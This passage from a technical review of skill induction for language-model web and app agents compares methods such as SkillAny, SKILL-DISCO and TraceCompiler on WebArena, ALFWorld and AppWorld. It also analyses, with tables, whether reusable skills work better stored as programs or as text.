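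A model selects the windows that contain a reusable procedure. For each one, it writes a function and a one-sentence description of what the function does and on what kind of page. The main rule is that every element number the function takes as an argument must be visible on the page where the agent calls it. In the reviews task, a function can type the word and then click Search, but it can't click All Reviews first, because the search box appears only after that click. SkillAny then tests each function much as Agent Skill Induction does, by substituting it into the old trajectory and running the result. On average, each approved trajectory had 25.4 windows, which yielded 8.8 candidates, of which 4.3 passed the test.

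This process creates many small functions, so the agent has to find the right one at the right moment. At each step, a model summarizes the current page in one or two sentences. SkillAny then scores each skill s by how closely its description d matches both the task g and the page summary r:

- score(s) = α · cos(g, d) + (1 − α) · cos(r, d)

Here cos measures the similarity of two embeddings, and α is 0.5, so the task and the page count equally. SkillAny keeps the 20 best-scoring skills and picks five of them one at a time, using the adjusted score 0.7 · score(s) − 0.3 · (similarity to the closest skill already picked). The second term penalizes near-copies, which overlapping windows produce and which could otherwise fill all five places. The agent sees these five skills for one step only, and may call one or use a primitive action instead.

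Li and colleagues compared this with whole-task skills and with choosing skills only at the start of a task. The table gives success rates in percent on three WebArena sites with GPT-4.1.

| Site | Whole-task skills, chosen once | Whole-task skills, chosen at every step | Short skills, chosen once | Short skills, chosen at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 30.8 | 31.6 | 27.4 | 34.6 |
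| Forum | 34.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 35.9 |
| Map | 30.3 | 31.4 | 28.5 | 32.3 |

Short skills did worse than whole-task skills when the agent had to choose at the start, but better when it could choose again at every step. This supports the main idea, though outside the shop, short skills solved only about one more task per site than whole-task skills. The penalty for near-copies also accounts for much of the gain. Without it, choosing short skills at every step scored 31.1% on the shop, 30.8% on the map and 31.4% on the forum, where choosing once scored 32.5%.

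Across all 764 WebArena tasks that involve a single site, SkillAny solved 37.6% with GPT-4.1, compared with 32.9% for Agent Skill Induction and 28.1% for an agent without skills. SkillAny's extra page summaries and skill processing require more model calls and time. On the three sites in the table, it made 9.4 model calls per task, compared with 5.4 for Agent Skill Induction, and took 1.57 times as long.

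The GitLab failures show how choosing functions by the current page can fail. In one task, the agent had to set the homepage address in its user profile, and its library contained a function for this. But the agent was on a page listing projects, so SkillAny offered it functions for browsing projects, and it never reached the page where the homepage function would have been useful. In another task, it had to count a user's commits (saved changes to code) between August and September 2022. It called `filter_commits_by_author`, which filtered by author but not by date, and then scrolled through the list until it ran out of steps.

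## Handling branches, new websites and changed tasks

A stored function performs its clicks without showing the model the pages in between, which causes trouble when one of those pages requires a choice. Wang, Mao and colleagues ran into this problem when they turned the text workflows of Agent Workflow Memory into functions. In their example, a function for booking a flight types a city such as "New York" into the form, and the site then lists nearby airports. The next step is to pick one, but the options depend on the city, so any choice written into the function in advance is made without seeing them.

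On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded tasks on real websites, these functions raised the share of correct steps from 45.1% to 46.4%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 4.8% to 3.6%. The fall may not be real, because the paper's discussion contradicts its table and gives 3.2% for both versions. The agent called a function in only 18.5% of tasks. Wang, Mao and colleagues suggested letting functions read the page while they run. This requires conditions and loops, which the agent has to infer because the recordings don't contain them.

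### What one recording leaves out

A recording contains only what happened, so the five actions recorded for the reviews task don't show what to do if the matches fill several pages or the site has logged the agent out.

Loops are hard to recognize for a similar reason. If an agent opens two drawers and finds a book in the second, the rule could be "open two drawers" or "open drawers until the book turns up". A recording also doesn't show which values are fixed. If an agent asks a friend for $20 through a payment app, the $20 might be an amount the user chose, a share of a bill that the agent looked up, or the same amount every month.

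A written summary of the recording doesn't restore the missing information and can lose more. *Workflow-to-Skill* (2026) lists branch criteria, retry rules and stopping conditions among the details that free-form summaries tend to drop. *MIND-Skill* (2026) describes how hard it is to choose a level of detail. A skill that keeps the names and field paths of one task won't fit the next, but one that states only the goal adds nothing to the user's request. A useful skill falls between the two and records conventions that are hard to guess without having done the task, such as requesting further pages of results until one comes back empty.

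### Inferring conditions from recorded states

*Lifting Traces to Logic* (Shao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction, which stores each skill as a flowchart. While a skill runs, a language model only reads each observation and updates a list of facts, such as `is_closed(fridge_1)` or `contains(fridge_1, apple_2)`. Ordinary software then follows the flowchart and uses those facts to select the next action.

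A skill for fetching an item from a container looks like this in outline:

```
go to the container
if the container is closed: open it
target = any item of the wanted type in the container
if there is one: take target
otherwise: stop and report "target not found"
```

The third line is a variable binding. The skill stores a rule for finding a suitable item in whatever the agent sees now, rather than "apple 2", the item in the recording. A flowchart can also loop over a list, and it always ends in success or in a failure with a stated reason.

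To build the flowchart, the system tests drafts against recorded expert attempts instead of rerunning them in the environment. A draft is consistent with a recording from a given state if, starting there, it produces the same actions as the expert. The system looks for the skill π that maximizes

- Σ |R(τ, π)| − λ|π|

where R(τ, π) is the set of states in recording τ from which the skill is consistent, |π| is the skill's complexity, and λ sets the penalty for complexity. The sum runs over all recordings of the same subgoal.

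The objective covers every state in a recording, not only the first, so even one recording can show that a skill needs a condition. For example, an expert might go to a closed fridge, open it and take an apple. Once the fridge is open, the right next action is to take the apple. A fixed script that always opens the fridge is wrong from that state, so the model that writes the skill adds a check for whether the fridge is closed.

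The system first fits a separate skill to each recording in this way. It then merges the skills, starting each round with the recording that the shared skill covers worst. It accepts a merge only if the new skill covers everything the old one did and more. To merge two skills, the model may add a condition, turn a specific object into a parameter, copy a part from one skill to the other, or replace repeated steps with a loop.

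This method can't check a branch that appears in no recording, because there are no expert actions to compare it with. Shao and colleagues' system adds such branches during use. When a skill fails, it returns a reason, for example that the fridge is still closed, and the model plans a recovery. If the recovery works, the system adds it to the flowchart at the point of failure, but treats it as provisional until it has worked again. If the recovery fails, the system adds a warning to the skill's description so that the agent won't call the skill in that situation.

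Shao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on ALFWorld, the household simulation; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and TextCraft, where the task is to craft items from Minecraft recipes. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored skills (ReAct) | 85.8 | 20.0 | 62.0 |
| Agent Workflow Memory, offline | 88.6 | 32.2 | 66.3 |
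| Agent Workflow Memory, online | 91.3 | 30.0 | 92.5 |
| Agent Skill Induction | 70.6 | 7.5 | 77.8 |
| Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction, no repair during use | 93.5 | 30.5 | 78.5 |
| Neuro-Symbolic Skill Induction, full | 98.0 | 44.5 | 95.2 |

The fairest test of the inferred conditions compares the version without repair to offline Agent Workflow Memory, since both learn only from the given recordings. The flowcharts score higher on ALFWorld and TextCraft and slightly lower on WebShop. Repair during use adds 14 points on WebShop and almost 17 on TextCraft, but only 4.5 on ALFWorld. The amount of starting material probably explains much of this difference. The WebShop skill came from a single recorded purchase, and the three TextCraft recordings covered only the simplest recipes, so most of the branches had to come from later failures. ALFWorld had two recordings for each of six task types.

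Agent Skill Induction, which writes functions without this kind of state-based branching, did worse on WebShop than an agent with no skills. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the missing conditions. The flowcharts contained about 7.4 primitive actions per skill and also handled longer tasks. In their analysis, the flowcharts succeeded on tasks of more than 50 steps, while the baselines solved none that took more than 22.

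The method needs a list of possible facts for each environment. Shao and colleagues wrote these lists for all three benchmarks. The WebShop list includes whether an item fits the budget and whether the agent has selected the right option. Someone would have to write a new list for a new kind of site, and a skill can't branch on a fact that isn't in the list. A flight-booking skill, for example, would need a fact for "the page is showing a list of airports". The skill also chooses each branch based on the facts the model extracts, so if the model misreads a page, the skill takes the wrong branch.

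### Comparing many successful attempts

Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-DISCO*, infer loops and conditions by comparing attempts at different tasks. In one of their examples, an agent looking for a book opens two drawers, then checks a desk and a bed. Another agent, looking for a mug, checks two shelves and then opens two drawers. The two attempts visit different places, but one short program covers both:

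```
repeat
    go to the next location
    if it can be opened: open it
    look for the target
until the target is found
take the target
```

The theory behind this treats the environment as a finite-state machine. It has a limited number of states, and an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. A successful attempt is then a path through a graph of states, and a skill is a piece of that graph, with parameters for objects and places, that turns up in many paths. The agent never sees the graph, so Guo and colleagues approximate it in five stages:

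1. A language model rewrites each successful attempt as a Python-like program with explicit loops and conditions.
2. It splits the program into operations that each achieve a subgoal, and discards those with only one action.
3. It groups operations from different attempts that follow the same pattern, and keeps the groups that cover many attempts.
4. It writes a specification for each group, with parameters, preconditions, expected results and side effects.
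5. It writes a Python function from the specification and runs it on tasks set aside for testing. Functions that fail go back for rewriting, and those that keep failing don't enter the library.

A model does the grouping in the third stage by judgment, because exact graph matching would require a lot of computation and be sensitive to noise. The theory therefore describes what the system is meant to find but doesn't guarantee that the system will find it.

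Guo and colleagues built one library from 200 ALFWorld training tasks and another from the first 406 WebArena tasks, then tested them on 134 and 406 other tasks, respectively. The ALFWorld library contained 5 functions and the WebArena library 20, while an offline version of Agent Skill Induction produced 110 and 146. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o solved 129 tasks without the library when it acted by writing code, and 133 with it. An agent that issued one action at a time had more room to improve, and its success rate rose from 82.0% to 92.4%. On WebArena, the library increased the number of tasks this kind of agent solved from 97 to 118, compared with 100 for the offline version of Agent Skill Induction. Guo and colleagues split WebArena by task order, not by template, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

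An experiment on ALFWorld shows how much comparing across attempts matters. Guo and colleagues had the system write functions from each attempt separately, which produced 43 overlapping functions. The agent solved 71 of 134 tasks with this library and 129 with no library. With the library, it often picked the wrong variant or fell back on long runs without useful feedback. When they kept the grouping but left the procedures as text, the agent solved 130. Grouping therefore mostly prevented harm, at least for a model that barely needed help with these tasks.

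Weaker models had more room to improve. With the library GPT-4o had produced, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B went from 54.5% to 98.5% on ALFWorld. Gains were smaller on WebArena, where GPT-4o-mini did not improve. The functions also showed more faults on websites. On WebArena, 21.5% of calls ended in an execution error, compared with none on ALFWorld.

### Working out where each value came from

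El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, concentrate on which values to fix and which to leave open. Their system groups recordings of the same kind of request and tries to turn each group into a workflow that needs a model for as few steps as possible. It works with calls to software interfaces, where every argument is on record. Each argument gets one of five labels, illustrated here for a workflow that requests money from a friend:

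| Label | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same in all recordings, and not taken from the user's request | The account's email address |
| User input | Taken from the request | The friend's name |
| Copied output | Returned by an earlier call | The access token from the login |
| Transform | Computed from other values by a fixed rule | A bill divided by the number of diners |
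| Remaining model decision | Requires an understanding of language or context | A suitable note for the request |

Only values with the last label justify a language-model call at run time. The labels depend on how a value behaves, not its name. An access token can look like a constant because it stays the same throughout a session, but it expires, so the workflow has to copy a fresh one from each new login.

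To label a value as a copied output, the system must establish that it came from the earlier call. The order of the calls is weak evidence, since an agent may do unrelated things in sequence. TraceCompiler records a dependency of call b on call a only if an argument of b contains a value from a and the system can rule out every other source, including the user's request, default settings and all other earlier calls. If two sources remain possible, it marks the link as suspected and doesn't use it to determine the order of steps.

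El Yadouni and Li checked a simplified, fully automatic version of this rule on T1, a collection of travel-planning dialogues whose true dependencies are known. The rule found 94.3% of the 15,775 real dependencies, and 92.8% of the dependencies it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was about 0.94, compared with 0.71 for assuming that each call depends on the previous one.

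The system can also use arguments to interpret repeated calls. If an agent makes similar calls with slightly different arguments until one works, those are retries, and the workflow needs only the last. If the agent searches once for each song on a list, the searches are separate operations and can run at the same time. A page number that increases from 0 to 1 to 2 while the query stays the same indicates a loop.

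The paper reports two attempts to compile tasks from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. The first task was to request money through Venmo, a payment app. The recorded agents had made 34 calls, and the compiled workflow needed 11. El Yadouni and Li tested the workflow by leaving out one recording at a time and running the workflow on the omitted recording's task. Over these runs, it passed 15 of the benchmark's 21 checks on the final state of the apps. The run that failed needed a branch that didn't occur in the other recordings, so the workflow escalated the case instead of sending a request.

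The second task involved Spotify and the to-do list app Todoist. The system refused to compile it because it included an irreversible action and the recordings didn't make clear what that action should be. Refusing in such cases is sensible because a wrong guess about a payment or a deletion may be permanent, whereas reading the wrong page wastes only a little time.

Both results are encouraging, but they are only two cases. A language-model agent did the compiling by following written instructions, and El Yadouni and Li did not record which version of the model they used, so another run might turn out differently. They also did not measure what compiling costs or test the component that matches new requests to workflows. The missing test is a serious gap for the Venmo workflow, where a wrong match could start a money request the user never wanted.

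### Moving to another website

Even a skill with all the right branches may not fit a different site. Wang and colleagues tested this by having an agent use skills on real sites after Agent Skill Induction had learned them on WebArena's practice sites. They tried the shop's skills on Target, the forum's on Reddit and the map's on Google Maps. The agent did ten tasks on each real site, all of them searches for information, so that it couldn't buy anything or change a password by mistake. They also tested text workflows from Agent Workflow Memory, and versions of both methods that could revise their skills or learn new ones on the real site. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, with partial credit, followed by the average number of steps.

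| Skills | Target | Reddit | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 / 5.4 | 40.0 / 4.8 | 63.3 / 7.4 |
| Text | 80.0 / 5.0 | 56.7 / 4.8 | 100.0 / 6.2 |
| Programs | 90.0 / 3.4 | 76.7 / 4.4 | 93.3 / 4.4 |
| Text, with updates | 80.0 / 5.4 | 63.3 / 5.8 | 100.0 / 7.2 |
| Programs, with updates | 90.0 / 3.2 | 76.7 / 4.0 | 93.3 / 4.2 |

Agents with program skills did better than agents with no skills on all three sites. They also took fewer steps than agents with text skills (p = 0.038), but the difference in success rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.167). Each site had ten tasks, so a single task changes a site's success rate by ten percentage points. Updating the programs saved a fraction of a step and left success unchanged. Updating the text skills raised success on Reddit but made the agent take more steps on all three sites.

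Some functions carried over well. Searching for a product works in much the same way on most shops, so the agent could use `search_product` on Target straight away. Its sorting function did not fit, because the practice shop sorts products through a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar. The agent usually noticed the mismatch and rarely tried to call the old sorting function, which helps to explain why that function caused so few problems.

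Text workflows can help an agent on unfamiliar sites even when they come from unrelated fields. On Mind2Web, Wang, Mao and colleagues gave GPT-4 workflows picked at random from other fields, so an agent working on a social network might read about shopping. It got 32.6% of steps right, compared with 18.6% for MindAct, an earlier agent without workflows. Workflows learned during the test raised this only slightly, to 35.5%. Much of the gain must therefore come from general web habits or from other differences between the two agents. Both agents rarely completed a whole task (0.7% with the random workflows, 1.0% for MindAct).

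The sorting problem suggests keeping what a skill does apart from how one site does it. PolySkill, which Yu, Li and colleagues presented in 2025, takes this approach, and *Beyond Domains* (2026) describes it as using polymorphic abstractions across websites. Polymorphism is an idea from programming, in which several pieces of code share one interface and the program runs whichever piece suits the case at hand. Applied to sorting, it would look like this:

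```
sort_results(order)
    practice shop: choose the order in the drop-down menu
    Target:        open the sidebar, then choose the order
```

The agent, and any larger skill that includes sorting, calls `sort_results` on both sites. If Target redesigns its sidebar, only the Target code needs repair. A third shop still needs its own code, but the interface defines what that code must do. This separation works only if `sort_results` has the same meaning on every site. Sorting by price could include delivery on one shop and leave it out on another, and a larger skill that uses the interface would then compare prices with delivery to prices without it.

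Other methods make the code less specific. In *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a skill can describe a page element in words, and a model that reads the page finds the matching element when the skill runs. The skill then still works if a search box moves or its element number changes. *Beyond Domains* retrieves old skills whose pattern of interaction resembles what the new site requires, even if the site belongs to a different field.

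*Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) provides some evidence that interfaces change more often than procedures. Cao adapted a program that finds prices for almonds and rice crackers to six versions of a simulated shop. The third version needed new code for reading titles and prices, the fourth for finding buttons and the edge of the results, and the fifth for submitting a search. The sixth needed nothing new. By Cao's account, the written procedure (search each category, reject unsuitable products, add up the lowest prices) stayed the same throughout. But a person did the adapting with an assistant's help, and the program never read the procedure, so this is weak evidence of how an agent would cope alone.

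### When the procedure no longer fits the task

A changed task can be harder to notice than a changed page. Cao's procedure finds the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers and adds their prices. If the shop introduces a discount for buying two particular products together, the procedure becomes a stale skill, one whose assumptions no longer hold. Every step still works, but the total may no longer be the lowest.

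Cao distinguishes between a procedure that doesn't match the task, an error, and an error caused by the procedure. An agent may read an outdated instruction and still answer correctly. It may also answer wrongly for some other reason, so the experiment includes runs with no procedure for comparison. The model, Qwen3 8B, is small by current standards. It received the product data in the prompt and did no browsing. Each of the eight tasks, grouped in four pairs, ran once with the original procedure, once with a paraphrase of it, once with a version adapted to tables, and once with no procedure, for a total of 32 runs.

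In the first pair, the user's order changed from one of each product to four packs of almonds and three of rice crackers. An agent that followed the old procedure literally would add two unit prices and report $5, but the right answer was $17. The second pair presented the same products as search results or as a complete table, although the procedure was written for an agent that had to search. In the third, which introduced a discount, the two cheapest products cost $8 together, but another combination cost $7 after $5 off. The fourth also involved a discount, and in one of its tasks the model had to combine separate pieces of information to work out which products qualified.

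The model never made the error that the outdated procedure would have caused. It reported $17 in all four runs with the larger order and found the discounted pair every time. Cao concludes that a mismatched procedure does not necessarily do harm when the prompt describes the current task clearly and completely.

That conclusion rests on very few relevant runs. Only two of the eight runs in the first pair combined the larger order with a procedure that ignored quantities, because the table version told the model to apply them. In one case from an earlier pilot, the model chose more expensive almonds and reported $36.80 with either the original or the table version, but found the right answer of $20 without a procedure. Eighteen follow-up runs produced one more error, a price taken from the wrong product, but showed no repeating pattern, and Cao leaves the cause open.

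The result also applies only to text, which the model can ignore. A function that looks up the lowest price in each category and returns the sum would return $8 in the discount task, even if the page clearly showed the offer. The agent could catch the mistake if it saw the offer before or after the call, but it would have to doubt a function that had worked many times before.

### Visible and silent failures

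The sorting function fails visibly on Target. The drop-down menu is missing, so the agent can tell that the function won't work and sort the products by hand. The price function fails silently. It runs to the end and returns a believable number, so neither the agent nor the user has an obvious reason to doubt it. A site can also cause a silent failure without changing its buttons. If the shop in the reviews task began to show only last month's reviews by default, the old search function would still find the box, type the word and produce a list, but the agent would report too low a count.

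Guo and colleagues print the full code of a function that submits a post to WebArena's forum. If it can't find the title field, the body field or the right forum, it stops and returns a specific reason that the agent can act on, such as "Title field not found." But if the caller supplies a link and the function can't find the field for it, it submits the post without the link. After submitting, the function reports success if the page contains the word "submitted" or "created". A page that labels older posts "submitted by" their authors would pass this check even if the site had rejected the new one. If the site accepts the post but shows neither word, the function reports a failure, and the agent may well post it again.

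Their search function for ALFWorld has a subtler fault. It goes from place to place, opens whatever is closed, and stops when the observation text contains the target's name. Because the code compares plain strings, "pen" also matches "open", so a search for a pen could report success as soon as the function reads that a drawer is open. This would not count as an execution error, so the error rate of zero on ALFWorld doesn't rule out such mistakes.

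A skill can expose some silent failures by checking its own result. *SCAFFOLD* attaches conditions to each skill that should hold before and after it runs, and a language model checks them against the current page. For the forum function, the condition could be that the new post is visible with its title and link, which would expose a missing link if the model reads the page correctly. But a check can miss a failure if its condition relies on the same outdated assumption as the skill. For the shopping procedure, a natural condition is that the basket contains the cheapest product in each category, and the $8 basket in Cao's discount task meets that condition.

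## Whether programs make agents more reliable than text

Stored functions are less flexible than text, but each call replaces several decisions that the model could get wrong. The case for programs is that avoiding these errors outweighs the loss of flexibility.

### Counting decisions

Suppose an agent gets each decision right with probability p, and a single wrong decision makes the task fail. If the errors are independent, the agent completes a task of n decisions with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 95% of the time completes a 20-decision task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

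If the agent has four functions that each perform a different four of the 20 actions, it makes four calls and chooses the remaining four actions itself, for a total of eight decisions. Its chance of success rises to 0.95⁸, or about 66%, although it is no better at any single decision.

This assumes that the functions always work. If each call works with probability r, the chance of success is 0.95⁸ × r⁴. That is about 44% when r is 90%, but 27% when r is 80%, which is worse than having no functions. Each call saves three decisions by replacing four with one, so functions help only if r is above 0.95³, or about 86%.

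The errors may not be independent either. An agent that misunderstands 64% of requests but makes no other mistakes also succeeds 36% of the time, and functions would not help it. A call may also be harder to get right than a click, because the agent has to pick a suitable function and fill in its arguments. SkillWeaver's agent made both kinds of mistake.

The main objection is that a script can't correct itself midway, as the flight-booking function showed. If an agent that clicks one element at a time repairs half of its errors, p is effectively 97.5%, and 20 decisions succeed about 60% of the time. Unless the agent can also repair what a function got wrong, the function then has to work on about 93% of calls to be worth using, and this threshold rises as the agent gets better at recovering.

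Text workflows can instead help by raising p. If reading a workflow raises p from 95% to 98%, the agent gets all 20 decisions right with probability 67%, about the same as the agent with functions. This arithmetic explains how programs could help, but experiments are needed to find out whether they help more than text.

### Programs and text on WebArena

Wang and colleagues compared three agents on WebArena, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One could call functions that had passed Agent Skill Induction's admission test, one read text workflows from Agent Workflow Memory, and one had no skills. The table gives success rates in percent.

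| Tasks | Programs | Text | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.4 | 36.3 | 32.7 |
| Shop | 40.1 | 34.8 | 32.6 |
| Shop administration | 44.0 | 39.0 | 36.8 |
| Forum | 54.7 | 51.9 | 36.8 |
| GitLab | 32.2 | 28.9 | 26.1 |
| Map | 43.1 | 39.4 | 38.5 |
| Several sites in one task | 20.8 | 18.8 | 20.8 |

The paper's abstract reports that programs outperform no skills by 23.5% and text by 11.3%. These are relative gains, based on scores of 40.4% with programs, 32.7% with no skills and 36.3% with text. The absolute gains are 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points, or about 63 and 33 of the 812 tasks.

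Programs did best on all five sites, which makes a lucky result less likely, but their lead over text is small for a single run. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to +8.8 points. Comparing the runs task by task could narrow this interval, and accounting for the similarity between tasks from the same template could widen it. The lead over no skills is clearer, with an interval of roughly 3 to 12 points.

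The step counts only partly fit the accumulation argument. The agent with programs averaged 5.0 steps per task, compared with 5.6 for the agent without skills. If errors were independent, the 32.7% success rate of the agent without skills would mean that it was right at about 82% of steps. At that rate, it would complete about 37% of tasks if each took five steps. On this crude estimate, shorter attempts explain about half of the 7.7-point gain. Success may also shorten attempts, because an agent that is lost tends to keep clicking. The agent with text took the most steps, 5.9, but still solved more tasks than the agent without skills, so text must have helped by improving its decisions.

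### Longer tasks

If errors accumulate, programs should have a larger advantage on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues wrote longer tasks that repeat similar work several times. One extends the reviews task from the first section by having the agent count the reviews that contain each of five terms, including "satisfied" and "disappointed". In another, the agent must put five different products in a shopping cart. The agent earns credit for each checkpoint it reaches, such as a correct count for one term.

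Averaged over the five sites, the agent with programs reached about 80% of checkpoints and took 15.0 steps, the agent with text reached 59% and took 20.6, and the agent without skills reached 41% and took 24.5. The difference between programs and text was statistically significant for both checkpoints (p = 0.023) and steps (p = 0.007). The checkpoint gap was largest on the map site, at 35 percentage points, and smallest on GitLab, at 5.

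In one task, the agent had to change a billing address and a shipping address. Without skills, it reached the 50-step limit. With skills written as text, it finished in 27 steps, and with functions for opening the address page and updating an address, it finished in four. Text was enough to complete this task, but the agent needed far fewer steps with programs.

These results support the accumulation argument better than the main benchmark does, but the set is small, with five tasks listed for each site. Wang and colleagues also chose this kind of task because its repetition suits programs. A long task that requires a different judgement at every step would offer fewer chances to reuse a function.

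### What changed besides the format

The agent with programs differed from the agent with text in four ways, and any of them could have produced its lead:

- Wang and colleagues ran each function before storing it, but stored text workflows without running them.
- The functions were code, and the workflows were written steps.
- The functions were short, while some workflows covered more than one job.
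- The agent called the functions but only read the workflows.

Another experiment on the shopping site tests some of these differences separately. The last column gives the whole number of tasks, out of the site's 187, that each success rate corresponds to.

| Skills | Use | Success (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested text | Read | 32.6 | 61 |
| Tested programs | Read | 36.4 | 68 |
| Tested text | Read | 39.0 | 73 |
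| Tested programs | Called | 40.1 | 75 |

To make the tested text, Wang and colleagues took functions that had passed the admission test and rewrote them as text workflows. With these workflows, the agent solved 12 more tasks than it did with untested text. Letting the agent call the functions added only two more tasks, or 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The starting figure of 32.6% is uncertain. The paper's main results give 34.8%, or 65 tasks, for untested text on this site, and 32.6% for an agent with no skills. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If 65 is the right number, tested text added eight tasks and calling still added two, so the conclusion holds.

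Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to testing, but the content of the skills changed too. One of the untested workflows combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, which is poor guidance for adding it to the cart. Another, for finding gaming accessories, began by opening the Video Games category. The tested text came from short functions such as `search_product`, which does one job for any product. An experiment with untested short functions would show how much the testing itself contributed, but the table doesn't include one.

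When the agent can only read a skill, the same content works better as text than as a program. The difference in the two middle rows is five tasks, probably because the agent no longer tries to call functions it can't run.

### Text, code and callable workflows on Mind2Web

The earlier tests of Agent Workflow Memory on Mind2Web, the benchmark of recorded tasks, showed almost no difference between text and code that the agent only reads. Wang, Mao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the action lines of their workflows in English, turning `CLICK({submit-id})`, for example, into an instruction to click the submit button. They kept the descriptions and reasoning around each action the same. GPT-4 got 45.4% of steps right with the English version and 45.1% with the code version. It completed 3.6% of whole tasks with English and 4.8% with code, but success rates this low are weak evidence about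 which format is better.

The agent used the callable versions of these workflows in only 18.5% of tasks, so this was a weak test of calling. The agent also kept the text workflows in its memory, so the test measured the effect of adding functions to the text rather than replacing the text with them.

Mind2Web is also poorly suited to measuring the disadvantages of functions. A task fails if any step departs from the recording, so an agent gets no credit for noticing a mistake and recovering by another route. Such recovery should be the main advantage of text over a script. Even with much of that advantage removed, functions didn't raise the number of completed tasks.

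### A larger comparison that favours text

Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, varied the format and size of skills separately. They tested eleven models, from small open models with 4 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three benchmarks:

- AppWorld, the simulated apps described earlier, with 417 tasks
- OfficeBench, with 300 tasks involving emails, documents and spreadsheets
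- KramaBench, with 92 data-science tasks on real files

The experiments used two agents. The first works through a task in a single loop and writes one skill from the whole trajectory. The second has a planner that proposes a subtask, an executor that carries it out, and a summarizer that passes the results to the planner. This agent writes one skill per subtask. Both agents use the same prompt for writing skills in a given format and retrieve up to five skills at a time by matching descriptions.

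In the experiment, a text skill is a note with a procedure and some warnings, and a code skill is a Python function with the warnings as comments. The agent sees the code of each retrieved function and can also call it, so the comparison is between reading text and reading or calling code.

One AppWorld task, ordering all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon cart, shows how functions written from a whole task differ in size from those written from subtasks. The function written from the whole task kept the product's name as its default argument. The three functions written from subtasks logged in, filtered the cart and placed an order, and none was specific to benches.

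The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over all models and benchmarks.

| Source of each skill | No skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtask | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Agents scored higher with skills written as text than with skills written as code, by 2.9 points for whole-task skills and 1.4 points for subtask skills. Whole-task skills made the agent perform worse than having no skills, while the smaller subtask skills helped. To check whether the planner was responsible for this difference, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the agent that had used whole-task skills. Across two models, it scored an average of 9.9 points higher with them than with its own skills.

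### Where the advantage of text comes from

Most of text's advantage over code comes from two of the eleven models, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-Super-120B. With whole-task code, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 27.3% to 1.0% on AppWorld. In 69% of tasks it stopped within two steps, because it called a function written for an entire earlier task and then treated the new task as finished. On OfficeBench, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 32.3% to 5.0% and Nemotron-Super-120B from 28.3% to 12.7%. Without these two models, the average gap between text and code for whole-task skills shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.7. For subtask skills, leaving out Nemotron alone halves the gap, to about 0.7 points.

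The difference is real for those two models. Text again did better than code when Feng and colleagues reran the experiment on four models, including both of these, with the tasks in a new order. But the average doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model they tested, did better with subtask code than with subtask text on two benchmarks. On AppWorld it solved 68.3% of tasks with neither, 72.4% with text and 77.5% with code, the highest AppWorld score in the experiment. Across all eleven models, though, the researchers found no clear relation between a model's ability and the gap between formats.

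Feng and colleagues explain the results with a score for how useful a skill is likely to be. It rests on cⱼ, the similarity between the skill s and the instruction of task j, where there are N tasks in total:

- specificity(s) = Pr[maxⱼ cⱼ ≥ cos(tᵢ, tₖ)]
- abstractness(s) = exp(H(softmax(c / 0.1))) / N
- utility(s) = specificity(s) × abstractness(s)

Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its best-matching task as two random tasks, tᵢ and tₖ, are to each other. Abstractness is roughly the fraction of tasks to which the skill is relevant. To calculate it, softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and H, the entropy of those shares, measures how evenly they are spread. A skill for ordering weightlifting benches would probably be specific but not abstract, and advice to check one's work would be the reverse. A skill for filtering a cart could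 score reasonably well on both.

Text skills had higher utility than code skills at both sizes on every benchmark. The second agent solved 31.0% of the tasks in the group with the highest-utility skills, compared with 22.8% in the group with the lowest. Feng and colleagues then split each library in half by utility and gave an agent one half at a time. The agent did better with the high-utility half in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points.

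This is good evidence that broadly relevant skills are more useful, but it only partly explains why text outperformed code. The score uses only a skill's description, not its body, so a working function and a broken one with the same description get the same score. Part of the gap could also come from the separate prompts for text and code, if the text prompt leads models to write more general descriptions. The score also can't explain cases where a model calls one function and stops.

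Feng and colleagues also stored skills from every attempt, successful or not. In each condition, 75% to 83% of the skills came from tasks the agent had failed to solve. The system deleted functions that wouldn't load but never checked whether the others matched their descriptions. Many of these functions may well have been below the break-even point, where calling them does more harm than good. The experiment shows that untested text is safer than untested code, but not how tested code would have done.

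### Cleaned traces and SKILL.md files

Rewriting an agent's experience can make a large difference even when the original and the rewrite are both text. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared cleaned traces of past runs with skill files made from the same runs. A trace keeps the order of events, including explorations and failed branches. To make a skill file (SKILL.md), a model condenses the runs into one procedure with preconditions, steps, common failures and a final check.

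They chose command-line tasks, such as debugging a program or setting up a service, that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They assembled sets of five runs that ranged from all successes to all failures. The agent then attempted the same tasks again. Over 528 matched comparisons, it succeeded in 61.9% with a skill file, 55.9% with traces and 59.1% with neither.

Skill files outscored traces by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4). They outscored no past experience by only 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +8.0), so they may not have helped at all on average. The no-experience baseline is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis counts each of its 88 attempts six times, once for every mixture of successes and failures.

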